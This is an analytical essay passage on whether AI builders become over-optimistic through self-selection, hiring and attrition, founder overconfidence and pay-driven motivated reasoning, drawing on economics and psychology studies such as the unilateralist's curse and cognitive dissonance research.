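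*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies this idea to projects that affect everyone. Suppose several groups all want what is best for the world, and each can carry out a project without the others' consent. Each group estimates the project's value and proceeds if the estimate is positive. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate the value of a harmful project and go ahead with it.

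If the true value is *V*\*, the chance that at least one of *N* groups proceeds is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

where *F* gives the probability that a group's error is below a certain amount. Suppose that the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group will wrongly approve the project if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. It therefore holds back 84% of the time, and the chance that all of the groups hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself once for each additional group.

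| Groups able to proceed | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

None of the groups is selfish or biased, and their average estimate is about right, but only the highest estimate determines whether the project happens. In AI, a dangerous project could therefore go ahead even if most of the people capable of starting it rightly decided against it, and those working on it would be sincere enthusiasts. This is a reason to expect founders to be more optimistic than the people they hire, though it would take research on founders to show whether they are overconfident.

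A group can guard against the curse by asking what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic group. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious groups should be if true values also vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

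The groups could also take a majority vote, but Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to carry out a project may be skewed, since others may have lacked the ability only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among AI companies could be skewed in the same way, because it would exclude a talented engineer who decided ten years ago that nobody should build such systems and went into medicine instead.

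The curse can also work in the other direction. If any one of ten regulators could block a beneficial project with a true value of 1, the chance that at least one would do so is again 82%. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action, observing that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. They concede that much progress has come from such mavericks, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Both sides can disagree about whether optimists should act alone and still accept that the people who do will tend to be the most optimistic.

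### Hiring and leaving

The threshold model covers only people's own choice to join. Schneider's cycle of attraction, selection and attrition also covers who is hired and who leaves. Suppose half of those able to do the work apply to an AI company, as in the higher-salary case, and their mean estimate is 0.80. The company hires the more optimistic half of its applicants, which raises the mean to 1.27. The least optimistic fifth of those hired then leave, which raises it to 1.40. In percentages, the average rises from 70% to 77% to 78%. None of these steps is extreme, but together they undo most of the dilution that the higher salaries caused.

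The process can also reinforce itself. As the staff become more alike, a mild doubter who would once have fitted in becomes the most sceptical person in the office and may be the next to leave. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a university guide to Schneider's theory, describes it as a model of why workplaces feel distinctive and perpetuate themselves. The guide extends the theory to online communities, where people can leave more quietly.

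Evidence for the attraction step is weaker than the theory's popularity might suggest. In *People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave people job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs measured. Beliefs about AI may well influence who joins an AI company more than general personality does, because they directly affect whether the work seems worth doing, but this experiment did not test such beliefs.

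Employers may also screen for something other than optimism, such as the altruism that Zarkesh mentioned. An altruist might want to work on AI out of either hope or fear. But an employer can also select optimists unintentionally, for example by choosing candidates who seem excited about the product.

Sorting can make a company reckless even if everyone in it is responsible. Suppose that every engineer in the country would refuse to release an AI system with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that their honest estimates for a particular system range from almost nothing to 20%. A company that employs only engineers with estimates below 1% can release the system without objection, because its engineers all think the system meets the strict standard they share with everyone else.

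A field can fill with optimists without anyone planning it. A company's shareholders lose no more money if the world ends than if the company goes bankrupt, so a company that followed only its financial interests would accept a small risk of catastrophe to avoid a larger risk of bankruptcy. Companies whose staff are untroubled by the danger, or too shy to mention it, may release products sooner and outlast their competitors.

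Employees who do see the danger may also fail to prevent it. Each may expect to be replaced if they refuse a task, so all of them may keep working even though they would all prefer the company to stop. The company may also confine worrying results to a small team, so that most employees have no reason to object. Neither problem requires optimists, so a company's reckless behaviour is poor evidence of what its staff believe. This section describes what could happen, and only evidence from inside a company could show that it has.

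### People who join for other reasons

The threshold model assumes that people join only because of what they think of AI. In reality, many join because the problems are interesting or the job is prestigious, and some have no strong opinion about where the technology is heading. Suppose that a person's overall attraction to the job combines their estimate of AI with all of these other reasons, that everything follows a bell curve, and that the 16% who are most attracted join. Their mean estimate of AI is then

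1.53 × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between people's estimates and their overall attraction to the job. If the other reasons vary as much as the estimates do and are unrelated to them, *r* is 0.71 and the mean is 1.08. If the other reasons vary twice as much, the mean is 0.68, or about 9 percentage points in the running example. If beliefs about AI have no influence on who joins, the mean is 0. Sorting is thus weaker in a realistic workforce than in the simple model, but it does not disappear unless belief has nothing to do with joining.

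Fear changes the result more. Suppose people join if they think AI is either very good for the world (above 1) or so dangerous that they must help prevent a disaster (below −1). About 32% of people join, and their mean estimate is exactly 0, the same as the population's. The average would show no sign of sorting, even though nobody at the company has a moderate opinion. If only a quarter of those below −1 join, the mean rises to 0.92.

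If both hope and fear draw people into AI work, that could explain why builders differ so much from other people on how soon AI will be powerful, but not clearly on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who joins a company to bring about a wonderful future and someone who joins to prevent a terrible one both have to believe that AI will soon be powerful. Their views on speed would push the company's average in the same direction, while their views on outcomes would partly cancel out. The surveys fit this explanation, but they also fit another: builders may have learned from their work that AI is both more capable and more dangerous than they had thought.

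The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a historical example given by Bostrom and colleagues, joined the effort to build an atomic bomb out of fear. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He thought this threatened mankind and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

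The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. Rotblat's reasoning does not fit this model, because to him the value of a bomb depended greatly on whether the Allies or Germany built it. Builders who join a company because they trust it more than its rivals reason the same way. But they can also misjudge how much better their company is, and the people who most overrate its carefulness will be the most likely to join.

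Another assumption of the models is that people make their estimates independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems. Suppose that half of the variance in their errors comes from evidence they share. A shared error does not make one person more optimistic than another, so sorting can select only on the other half. The standard deviation of the differences between people falls from 1 to 0.71, and if 16% of people join, they are on average 1.08 above the overall mean instead of 1.53.

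Shared evidence also weakens the unilateralist's curse. With the same correlation between groups' errors, the chance that at least one group goes ahead with the harmful project falls from 58% to 41% for five groups, and from 82% to 54% for ten. But shared evidence also makes agreement between groups less reassuring. A majority vote among a very large number of groups would almost never approve the harmful project if their errors were independent, but would approve it about 8% of the time if half of the variation in those errors were shared, because the same evidence could mislead all of them.

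## Are founders overconfident before they start, or afterwards?

Founders are probably overconfident both before they start and afterwards. People who later start businesses are already more optimistic than their colleagues while they are still employees, and they seem to become more optimistic once they run a business. In the best data available, between about a third and two thirds of the extra optimism is present before they start the business, and that part is due to self-selection. Being a founder seems to produce the rest, though not necessarily because of money.

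An overconfident founder can overestimate her chance of success, rank herself too high among her competitors, or be too sure that her guesses are accurate. For each of these errors, as with Ruth and Karim, it matters whether researchers question a founder before or after she starts.

### Owners who had already committed themselves

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 members of an American small-business association who had recently become owners. Most had started their firms and about 30% had bought them. The median owner had been in business for 12 months. The survey asked owners for the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds that "any business like yours" would.

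| Answer | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |
| Odds of at least 7 out of 10 | 81% of owners | 39% of owners |
| Odds of 10 out of 10 | 33% of owners | 11% of owners |

Most owners (68%) thought their own chances of success were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse. Of the owners who were certain of success, about one in five gave similar businesses only an even chance. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

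Owners with good reason for confidence were hardly more confident than the rest. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital. Together these explained 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their own chances of success.

The researchers' main explanation was bolstering, the tendency to exaggerate the attractions of an option after choosing it. Psychologists had observed it in people who had just accepted a job, picked a political candidate or bet on a horse. The owners had committed heavily to their choice. Half had invested $20,000 or more, and the median owner worked at least 60 hours a week. Bolstering would also explain why badly prepared owners were as hopeful as well-prepared ones, since both had chosen to own a business.

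A survey of people who already own businesses cannot show that starting one made them more optimistic, because the answers would look much the same if only optimists started businesses. Owners who had just started were as optimistic as those who had been in business for 16 months or more, so any effect of becoming an owner must have come early, perhaps as soon as they decided to start.

### Choosing to compete

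An experiment can observe people as they decide. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had groups of students play a game in which each player chose privately, in each round, whether to enter a market. Players who stayed out earned nothing. A set number of top-ranked entrants shared $50 according to rank, and the other entrants lost $10 each.

If there was room for four entrants, the top four earned $20, $15, $10 and $5, and each additional entrant lost $10. With nine entrants, the gains and losses cancelled out. With ten or more, the average entrant lost money and would have done better to stay out.

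The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill in others. The experimenters measured skill at the end with puzzles or a trivia quiz. The prizes and losses were the same in both kinds of round, so the stakes could not explain a difference in entry. More players entered when skill counted. They also forecast fairly accurately how many others would enter, so they knew about the competition and apparently expected to beat it.

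For some sessions, the recruitment notice said that players who did well at trivia about sports or current events could earn more. So many of the people who volunteered for these sessions entered in the skill rounds that entrants, as a group, usually lost money. The volunteers knew they were good at trivia but did not allow enough for everyone else having volunteered for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

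The threshold model of joining shows how serious this mistake can be. Suppose that only the most skilled 16% of people volunteer. Someone who is better than 90% of the population will be better than only about 37% of the other volunteers. She would be wrong to expect to win, even though she is right that she is unusually skilled.

Since the players had no business to defend, bolstering cannot explain why they entered. But they may have entered for reasons other than overconfidence. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even if they do not overrate their chances. Their experiment supported this explanation, but they too observed reference group neglect. The market game is therefore better evidence that people underestimate self-selected rivals than that they overrate themselves.

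### Before and after in the same survey

To find out whether founders' optimism comes before or after they start a business, researchers need to question people who do not yet know they will become founders. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship* (2014), used the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991 with about 12,000 people. Every year, participants said whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time, worse off or about the same. A year later, they said which had happened.

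The researchers compared people at various stages of self-employment with employees who never became self-employed during the survey. They measured optimism in two ways. First, they estimated how much more likely each group was than the never self-employed to forecast being "better off", after adjusting for age, sex, education, marital status and how their finances were likely to turn out. Second, they calculated the average forecast error. They scored "better" as 1, "same" as 0 and "worse" as −1, then subtracted the outcome from the forecast, so a positive number means people expected too much.

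| Group | Extra chance of forecasting "better off" | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, never self-employed | 0 points | 0.138 |
| Employees, self-employed later | 3.6 points | 0.216 |
| Employees, self-employed next year | 5.9 points | 0.225 |
| Established self-employed | 11.2 points | 0.254 |
| In their last year of self-employment | 7.5 points | 0.160 |
| Employees, formerly self-employed | 4.6 points | 0.171 |

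Everyone expected a little too much, including people who never left paid work. Future founders expected more than other employees did, and established founders expected even more. After returning to paid work, former founders were about as optimistic as future founders.

The share of the gap that existed before people became founders depends on the measure. It was 3.6 of 11.2 points, or about a third, in the adjusted forecasts, and 0.078 of 0.116, or about two thirds, in the average forecast errors. Adjusting the errors for age, sex and education barely changes the second share. Dawson and colleagues prefer the adjusted forecasts because answers limited to "better", "same" and "worse" can distort forecast errors. The evidence that future founders were already more optimistic than other employees is stronger than the evidence that their optimism rose afterwards. Every method they tried showed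 the earlier difference, but some gave weaker evidence of the later rise.

The early optimism looks more like a temperament than just the optimizer's curse applied to a business idea, because these employees were overrating their finances while they still drew a salary, in many cases years before they left.

A rival explanation is that future founders were rational but unlucky. Suppose half of all workers would earn 100 in a job and the other half 50, but nobody knows in advance which group they are in. Anyone would earn 60 by working for themselves. Everyone therefore takes a job, expecting to earn the average of 75, and those who turn out to earn 50 leave to start businesses. A researcher looking back would find that these founders had overestimated their pay by 25, and might mistake them for optimists.

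Dawson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. First, the unlucky workers in the example make the same forecasts as everyone else and differ only in their outcomes, but real future founders made higher forecasts. Second, in some years the survey also asked employees whether they would like to start a business. Of those who said yes, 47% expected to be better off within a year, compared with 34% of those who said no. This comparison doesn't depend on who later left their jobs, so later disappointments could not have affected who counted as an aspiring founder.

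### What happens after the move

The rest of the gap could be a pay effect, since self-employed people keep what their business earns. It could also come from the many other things that change when someone starts a business. The survey can't separate these effects.

A new business's results are harder to predict than a salary, which leaves more room for optimism. People who plan complicated projects tend to treat the best case as the most likely one. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. More planning may not help, since Dawson and colleagues cite a study by Gavin Cassar which found that start-ups with formal plans made the least realistic forecasts. Founders also have more control over their work than employees do, and may overestimate their control over the results.

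The greater uncertainty of running a business could raise optimism even if nobody's temperament or reasoning changed. Suppose that people overestimate their income by their natural optimism, measured in pounds, multiplied by the uncertainty of the work. A job actually pays £30,000 and has an uncertainty of 1, while a business actually pays £28,000 and has an uncertainty of 3. A cautious person whose optimism is £500 expects £30,500 from the job and £29,500 from the business, so he stays in the job. An optimist whose optimism is £2,000 expects £32,000 from the job and £34,000 from the business, so she leaves. Her error grows from £2,000 to £6,000 on the day she starts the business, although her natural optimism hasn't changed. Work that encourages optimism therefore attracts optimists, which is roughly how Dawson and colleagues explain why the same people are optimistic before they start and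 more optimistic afterwards.

Founders may also become more confident after they start. De Meza (2017), in *Self employment attracts the optimist*, points out that someone who has made the bold decision to become self-employed will be tempted to justify it by being confident of success. This kind of motivated reasoning, called bolstering, doesn't require a financial motive.

The rise may also look larger than it was if less hopeful people quit sooner. About 30% of entrants leave within a year, and the established group included only people who had already been self-employed for a year and would remain so for at least another. Although the survey follows individuals, the main estimates compare groups that do not contain exactly the same people.

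Optimism drops when people return to paid work, but this does not identify what had raised it, because leaving a business removes the financial stake, the uncertainty and the need to defend the decision to start it all at once. The added optimism is best understood as the effect of becoming a founder, and pay is only one possible cause.

### Do optimists make worse founders?

Mistaken optimism might still be useful, because an optimistic founder may work harder, recover faster from setbacks and persuade customers better. The same four economists tested this with the same survey in *Curb Your Enthusiasm: Optimistic Entrepreneurs Earn Less* (2019). They measured the optimism of 618 future business owners while they were still employees, excluding the last year before they switched, and then looked at what they earned from their businesses.

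Employees whose optimism was one standard deviation higher were 21% more likely to become owners. Among those who became self-employed, the same difference in optimism was associated with earning about £283 a month less, a fifth of the group's average, after adjusting for what they had earned as employees. Owners with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average optimism. Among people who remained employees, optimists later earned about £48 a month more.

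Optimists did worse than others as founders but slightly better as employees, which suggests that they choose badly when deciding whether to start a business. A cautious employee will leave a job only for a good business idea, while an optimist will also leave for a mediocre one. If optimists were just less able, they should have done worse as employees too. They did slightly better because part of what the researchers measured as optimism was bad luck, and people tend to do better after an unlucky year.

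Optimists may also run their businesses worse. The researchers doubt this because realists would then earn the most, whereas in their data the most pessimistic owners did. With so few owners, though, it would be hard to detect whether earnings peaked among realists. The £283 loss is also uncertain, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to about £560.

To check that they had measured a lasting trait, the researchers looked at decisions unrelated to business. Married people who were too optimistic about their finances were more likely to divorce later, and heavy smokers were more optimistic than non-smokers. This supports the view that much of founders' optimism predates their businesses.

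### Inventors who would not stop

Inventors are a good test of how people respond to bad news because some pay for an expert opinion. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) studied independent inventors whom an evaluator had advised to give up. The advice reliably predicted how inventions would do, yet 29% of the inventors kept spending money on theirs and 51% kept spending time.

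Inventors were more optimistic than the general population, and the optimists among them were more persistent, spending 166% more than the pessimists after being told they should stop. The researchers measured overconfidence in their own judgement separately, and it made no difference. These inventors seem to have carried on because they expected good things to happen, not because they thought they were better judges than the evaluator.

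Past spending also mattered. An inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza's thesis on clients of a Canadian evaluation agency, likewise found that inventors who had put in more time were more likely to discount the expert's advice. Money and time already spent are gone whether or not the invention is any good, so they don't justify continuing, but they give the inventor a reason to want the advice to be wrong.

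This is some of the clearest evidence that commitment makes people resist bad news. It is less useful for deciding whether optimism or commitment came first, because the inventors had already committed before anyone measured their optimism. Dawson and colleagues make this criticism and add that inventors may be an extreme group.

### Could the founders be right?

Starting a business that will probably fail can still be a sensible choice. A 5% chance of £10 million is worth £500,000 on average, which is more than the £300,000 in salary that someone might give up for it. Inventions also usually fail but occasionally pay very well. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Astebro, 2003) examined 1,091 inventions, of which only 75 reached the market. Of those 75, 60% lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. An investor who had backed every invention in the sample would have earned 11.4% a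 year, which is more than safe investments paid but less than early-stage venture capital funds earned over the long run.

People also seem to like gambles with a small chance of a large prize for their own sake. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Skewness Seeking*, gave lotteries to students and to mature executives, and both groups took more risk when the lottery offered such a chance. Founding a company is therefore weak evidence of how likely the founder thinks success is.

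However, this justifies founders' choices, not their forecasts. An owner who thinks the business will probably fail but is worth trying should put its odds at, say, two out of ten. A third of Cooper's owners said ten out of ten. The British survey also asked people to predict their finances, not to judge whether the risk was worth taking.

Founders may also know things that outsiders don't. A baker who has watched a queue form outside the only other bakery in town has good reason to be more hopeful than national statistics suggest. But if such knowledge explained founders' optimism in general, their forecasts would come true more often. In the British survey, future founders forecast better finances than other employees did, but their finances turned out no better. We would also expect Cooper's owners to have been more confident when they had more experience and capital, but they weren't.

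Founders seem to learn something from experience. Dawson and colleagues mention a British study by Fraser and Greene in which self-employed people expected higher incomes than employees did, but the difference shrank the longer they had been in business. The study had no data on what people later earned, so it cannot show whether the early expectations were mistaken.

The objection that surveys favour survivors is more damaging, at least to Cooper's study, because it missed businesses that had failed within months. In one study that Cooper and colleagues cite, which traced firms through the Yellow Pages, 66% lasted two years and 50% lasted five, so about 76% of those that lasted two years went on to reach five. An average of 8.1 out of 10 looks much less overconfident compared with 76% than with 50%. An owner who has survived a year can also fairly claim better odds than "any business like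 yours", if that includes businesses that have yet to open.

Survival does not justify all of the owners' optimism. They had typically been in business for one year, not two, and nothing in the records supports certainty. If they had been reasoning sensibly from their own survival, those in business longest would have been the most confident, but they were not. Survival is hardly an objection to the British finding about future founders, because the researchers measured their optimism before they started their businesses.

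### From small businesses to AI companies

Most people in these studies had little in common with AI company founders. Nearly half of Cooper's owners were in retail, and the median investment was just over $20,000. The British survey defined self-employment by tax status, so it included accountants with an office over a shop. *Optimistic Entrepreneurs Earn Less* cites research by Hurst and Pugsley showing that most new businesses start small, stay small and do not innovate, which suits owners who mainly want to be their own boss.

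The findings about earnings are therefore the least likely to carry over to AI founders. The same paper cites a study by Levine and Rubinstein in which owners of incorporated businesses earned more than they had as employees, and only owners of unincorporated businesses earned less. Technology firms also seem more likely to survive than shops. Frontier AI companies have no long record to compare their founders' hopes with, so it is hard to say how much confidence would be too much.

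AI founders also depend on other people's money, which could affect their optimism in several ways. Investors may pick founders who sound sure of themselves, a selection step that a shopkeeper using savings doesn't face. Founders who spend years persuading investors may also persuade themselves, since people are more convincing when they believe what they say. But investors and board members can also tell a founder that a plan is bad, which is why Cooper and colleagues recommended that owners seek out such people. Outside funding also limits what founders lose if they fail, so someone with modest expectations might reasonably start an AI company.

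The biggest difference between AI founders and other founders is what they are optimistic about. A café owner only needs to believe in the café, whereas an AI founder is betting on a technology as well as a firm. Nearly all of this research concerns people's hopes for their own business or finances. *Optimistic Entrepreneurs Earn Less* cites work by Bengtsson and Ekeblom which found that self-employed people in Sweden were more optimistic than employees about the national economy. This hints that founders' optimism extends beyond their own firms, though optimism about the economy is not the same as optimism about the outcomes of AI.

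Reference group neglect probably carries over best to AI founders, because it requires only a contest that people enter when they think they are good. Someone who founds an AI company because she thinks she is more talented and more careful than most engineers may be right about both, but her rivals founded their companies for the same reason. Household surveys cannot establish what AI founders believed before they had companies, so that evidence has to come from the founders' own record.

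## How could pay change what a person believes?

People with money at stake may want a conclusion to be true, and this can influence which facts they remember, what they read and how much proof they demand. Pay can change their beliefs in this way even though nobody can decide to believe something just because it would be profitable. This bias can survive in intelligent people because it makes them feel better and often does them little harm.

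### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes wanting the right answer, whatever it is, from wanting a particular answer. People who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They accept it only if they can make a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but they make that case from a biased selection of what they know. They don't notice the bias or realise that they might have argued the opposite if they had wanted to. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

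In experiments that Kunda ran with Sanitioso and Fong, some people were told that introverts do better in life and others that extraverts do. Those told that introverts do better had a reason to see themselves as introverts. They recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and did so faster. But wanting to have the better trait had a limited effect on how people saw themselves. Extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whatever they had been told.

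If someone asks Karim whether his company is careful enough, he may think first of a launch it delayed and a colleague it thanked for reporting a flaw, and less readily of the safety test that a manager cut short. The examples he recalls are real, so he feels he is being objective.

Karim can be just as selective about what he reads. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites research showing that far more investors check their portfolios on days when the market is up than on days when it is down. Karim may also search a critical report for errors but accept a favourable one after a quick read. Strong enough evidence would still force him to accept bad news, so pay is more likely to shift his opinion than to reverse it.

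Critics in the 1970s pointed out that almost any result of this kind could be explained without assuming that people believe what they want to be true. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed. Karim might expect his company to succeed because his earlier employers did.

### Making peace with a choice

According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and they relieve it by changing one of them. "This technology is dangerous" conflicts with "I am helping to build it". Karim could resolve the conflict by resigning or by deciding that the technology is not so dangerous. If resigning means giving up his stock, he has a financial reason to change his mind instead.

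However, higher pay can produce less dissonance. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) describes an experiment in which Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a boring task had been fun. Students who received $1 later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 among students who had not told the lie. Those who received $20 hardly changed their view. They could tell themselves that they had lied for the money, so they had less need to believe what they had said.

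A high salary might let an employee keep doubting the work, because the money is reason enough to stay. Someone who took a pay cut to join has a greater need to believe in the work. Stock is different because it pays off only if the company does well, which gives its owner a reason to hope it will.

Later research narrowed the theory. According to Kunda, psychologists came to think that people feel dissonance when they freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because the choice threatens their view of themselves as decent and sensible. People change their attitudes less if they have another way to restore that view. An AI researcher who gives half of her salary to charity might therefore find it easier to keep admitting that her work is risky.

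Dissonance can also build gradually. Yang (2025), who models how past actions affect present views, notes that people who agree to a small favour are more likely to agree to a larger one later. An employee who has defended one rushed release may find the next one easier to defend.

### The worker who stops being afraid

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens applied cognitive dissonance to dangerous jobs in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, they argued that workers accept a dangerous job because it pays more, persuade themselves that it is safe, and then don't buy the safety equipment on offer.

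A simplified version of the model shows why this could happen. Let *p* be the true chance of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause, and *s* the price of equipment that would prevent it. The equipment goes on sale after the worker's first year in the job. Until then the worker lives with fear, which is as unpleasant as losing *F* × *b*, where *b* is what the worker believes the chance of an accident to be.

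The worker will buy the equipment only if *b* × *L* is at least *s*, so *b* must be at least *s*/*L*. The total cost of staying just worried enough to buy it is

*F* × *s*/*L* + *s*

The cost of believing the job is safe is *p* × *L*, because the worker feels no fear but remains exposed to the accident.

Suppose the chance of an accident is 5%, the loss is $100,000, the equipment costs $3,000, and *F* is $80,000. A worker who believes the risk is at least 3% will buy the equipment. Fear at that level is as bad as losing $2,400 (3% of *F*), which brings the total to $5,400 with the equipment. A worker in denial loses $5,000 on average. Denial is therefore better by $400, even though the equipment would prevent that average loss for $3,000. If fear were half as unpleasant, the total for staying worried would be $4,200, and the worker would buy the equipment.

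If the law made everyone buy the equipment, the worker could feel safe and be safe for $3,000. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of reasoning to argue that safety laws can benefit even workers who see no need for them. An AI employee who has stopped being afraid might similarly oppose a delay or an outside inspection that they once would have welcomed.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, describes the workers in this model as fully rational people who deliberately choose to be irrational, which is hard to imagine if taken literally. Kunda's account makes the model more plausible, because a person who searches memory selectively can arrive at a comforting belief without choosing it.

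Real workers don't seem to be in complete denial. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a study of 496 workers in which people in riskier industries were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. But a logger can know that logging is more dangerous than making clothes and still underestimate how dangerous it is.

Familiarity could also explain some of what looks like denial. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes studies in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of routine tasks but overestimated the risks of tasks that were unfamiliar or known as dangerous. If the workers were only trying to avoid fear, they should have underestimated the unfamiliar risks too. An engineer who uses an AI system every day without incident could become less worried in the same way, whether or not they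 own stock.

### Why a little optimism pays

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) starts from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier this year. But optimism also leads to worse decisions, so the beliefs that maximize a person's lifetime well-being balance the pleasure of anticipation against the harm from those decisions.

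This balance favours at least a little optimism. Suppose Karim would do best to keep 20% of his savings in company stock. If he keeps 21%, he is hardly worse off, because small changes make almost no difference close to the best choice. If he keeps 40%, he could be in serious trouble. The pleasure of optimism grows in proportion to the bias, while the loss grows roughly with its square. For a bias of *x* percentage points,

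net benefit = *ax* − *kx*²

where *a* measures the pleasure and *k* the cost of mistakes. The net benefit is greatest when *x* = *a*/(2*k*). With invented values of $40 for *a* and $2 for *k*, it changes as follows:

| Bias (percentage points) | Pleasure | Loss from worse decisions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $2 | $38 |
| 5 | $200 | $50 | $150 |
| 10 | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| 20 | $800 | $800 | $0 |

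The best bias is 10 points. If mistakes were four times as costly, it would be 2.5 points.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people can overestimate the chance of a gain only if it is possible, as winning the lottery is for someone who has a ticket. Stock gives an employee a possible gain to be optimistic about. People in the model especially like investments with a small chance of a huge gain, and will buy some that lose money on average because they enjoy looking forward to the gain. Stock in a young company often offers such a chance.

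In the model, identical people can also come to disagree. In one example, the true chance of a good outcome is 75%, but 78% of the investors come to believe it is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it. Differences of opinion about AI therefore don't prove that people differed before they had anything at stake.

### When colleagues look away

Bénabou's model explains how denial can spread through a group. Several people work on a project, and each decides whether to continue after receiving news about it. Each person's payoff is

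*θ* × (*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × colleagues' average effort)

where *θ* is the value of the project, *α* is the share of the payoff that depends on the person's own effort, and effort is 1 for continuing or 0 for stopping.

Suppose the news is bad, so *θ* is −100, and *α* is 0.2. If an employee's colleagues accept the news and stop, she can stop too and lose nothing. If they ignore it and continue, she will lose 80 even if she stops. In either case, denial would lead her to continue and lose another 20. But when her colleagues are in denial, it also spares her a year of dreading a loss she can't prevent. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

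Denial is less likely to spread when it benefits other people. If a project is disappointing but still worth something, colleagues who overrate it will work harder than they should. An employee who shares the proceeds of that extra work will find the bad news easier to accept.

Because of this difference, optimism about the risk of catastrophe could spread through an AI company much more easily than optimism about its commercial prospects. Colleagues who underrate the risk put everyone in danger, while those who overrate the commercial prospects may work harder and make everyone's stock more valuable, so their optimism need not spread.

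Leaders have the most influence in the model because their decisions affect their staff more than their staff's decisions affect them. Both realism and denial therefore spread from leaders to staff. But a leader's warnings alone would not make the truth easier to face, because employees have just as much to dread if an executive talks about extinction and keeps building at the same speed.

### One employee's incentives

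Karim's opinion barely affects what his company does. Suppose that seeing the risks accurately would give him a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If he values his own life at $10 million, accuracy is worth $1 to him. Suppose also that expressing doubts had a 1% chance of costing him his job and $300,000 of unvested stock. His expected loss would be $3,000, not counting his salary.

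An employee with doubts could keep them private and lose no stock. But he would then spend every day on work he thought might be disastrous and hide this from his friends at the office, so he would be more comfortable if he stopped doubting.

This argument is much weaker for an altruist. A one-in-ten-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 800 lives on average, so an altruist has a very good reason to get the answer right. However, few people feel 800 times as much concern for 800 lives as for one. The argument is also weaker for a chief executive or head of safety, whose beliefs can change the company's course, though they may also own much more stock.

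### Reasons to be accurate

Anyone who owns stock also has a financial reason to forecast accurately. Karim must decide whether to sell his shares when he can and whether to accept a job at a rival company, and too much optimism could lose him money. A catastrophe would also make his shares worthless and might kill him.

The optimism formula shows when this objection succeeds. Doubling Karim's stock doubles the pleasure he gets from expecting it to do well. If he can trade the stock, it also doubles what he loses by misjudging it, so the best bias stays at 10 points. If he can't sell for four years and has no decision to make, the loss from mistakes stays the same and the best bias doubles to 20 points. Stock that employees can't sell may therefore distort their beliefs more than stock they can sell.

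Fear of a disaster encourages people to judge the risk accurately only if they can do something about it. Otherwise, greater fear makes denial more tempting, as it does for the worker in the dangerous job.

Close attention doesn't guarantee an unbiased view either. Kunda describes an experiment in which people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They gave that person more attention and remembered more about them, but also liked them better than the others. An employee with stock in a company may similarly know far more about it than an outsider does and still overrate it.

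### What a pay effect would look like

If pay changes beliefs, employees with more stock should become more hopeful than otherwise similar colleagues with less, and someone who bets against the company should become gloomier. *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2008) gives the example of a person deciding whether to go on a picnic. An optimist who decides to go becomes more hopeful about the weather, but one who stays home does not, because the weather no longer affects them. If sorting alone explained the optimism, employees would have been hopeful before they had any stock and would remain hopeful after selling it.

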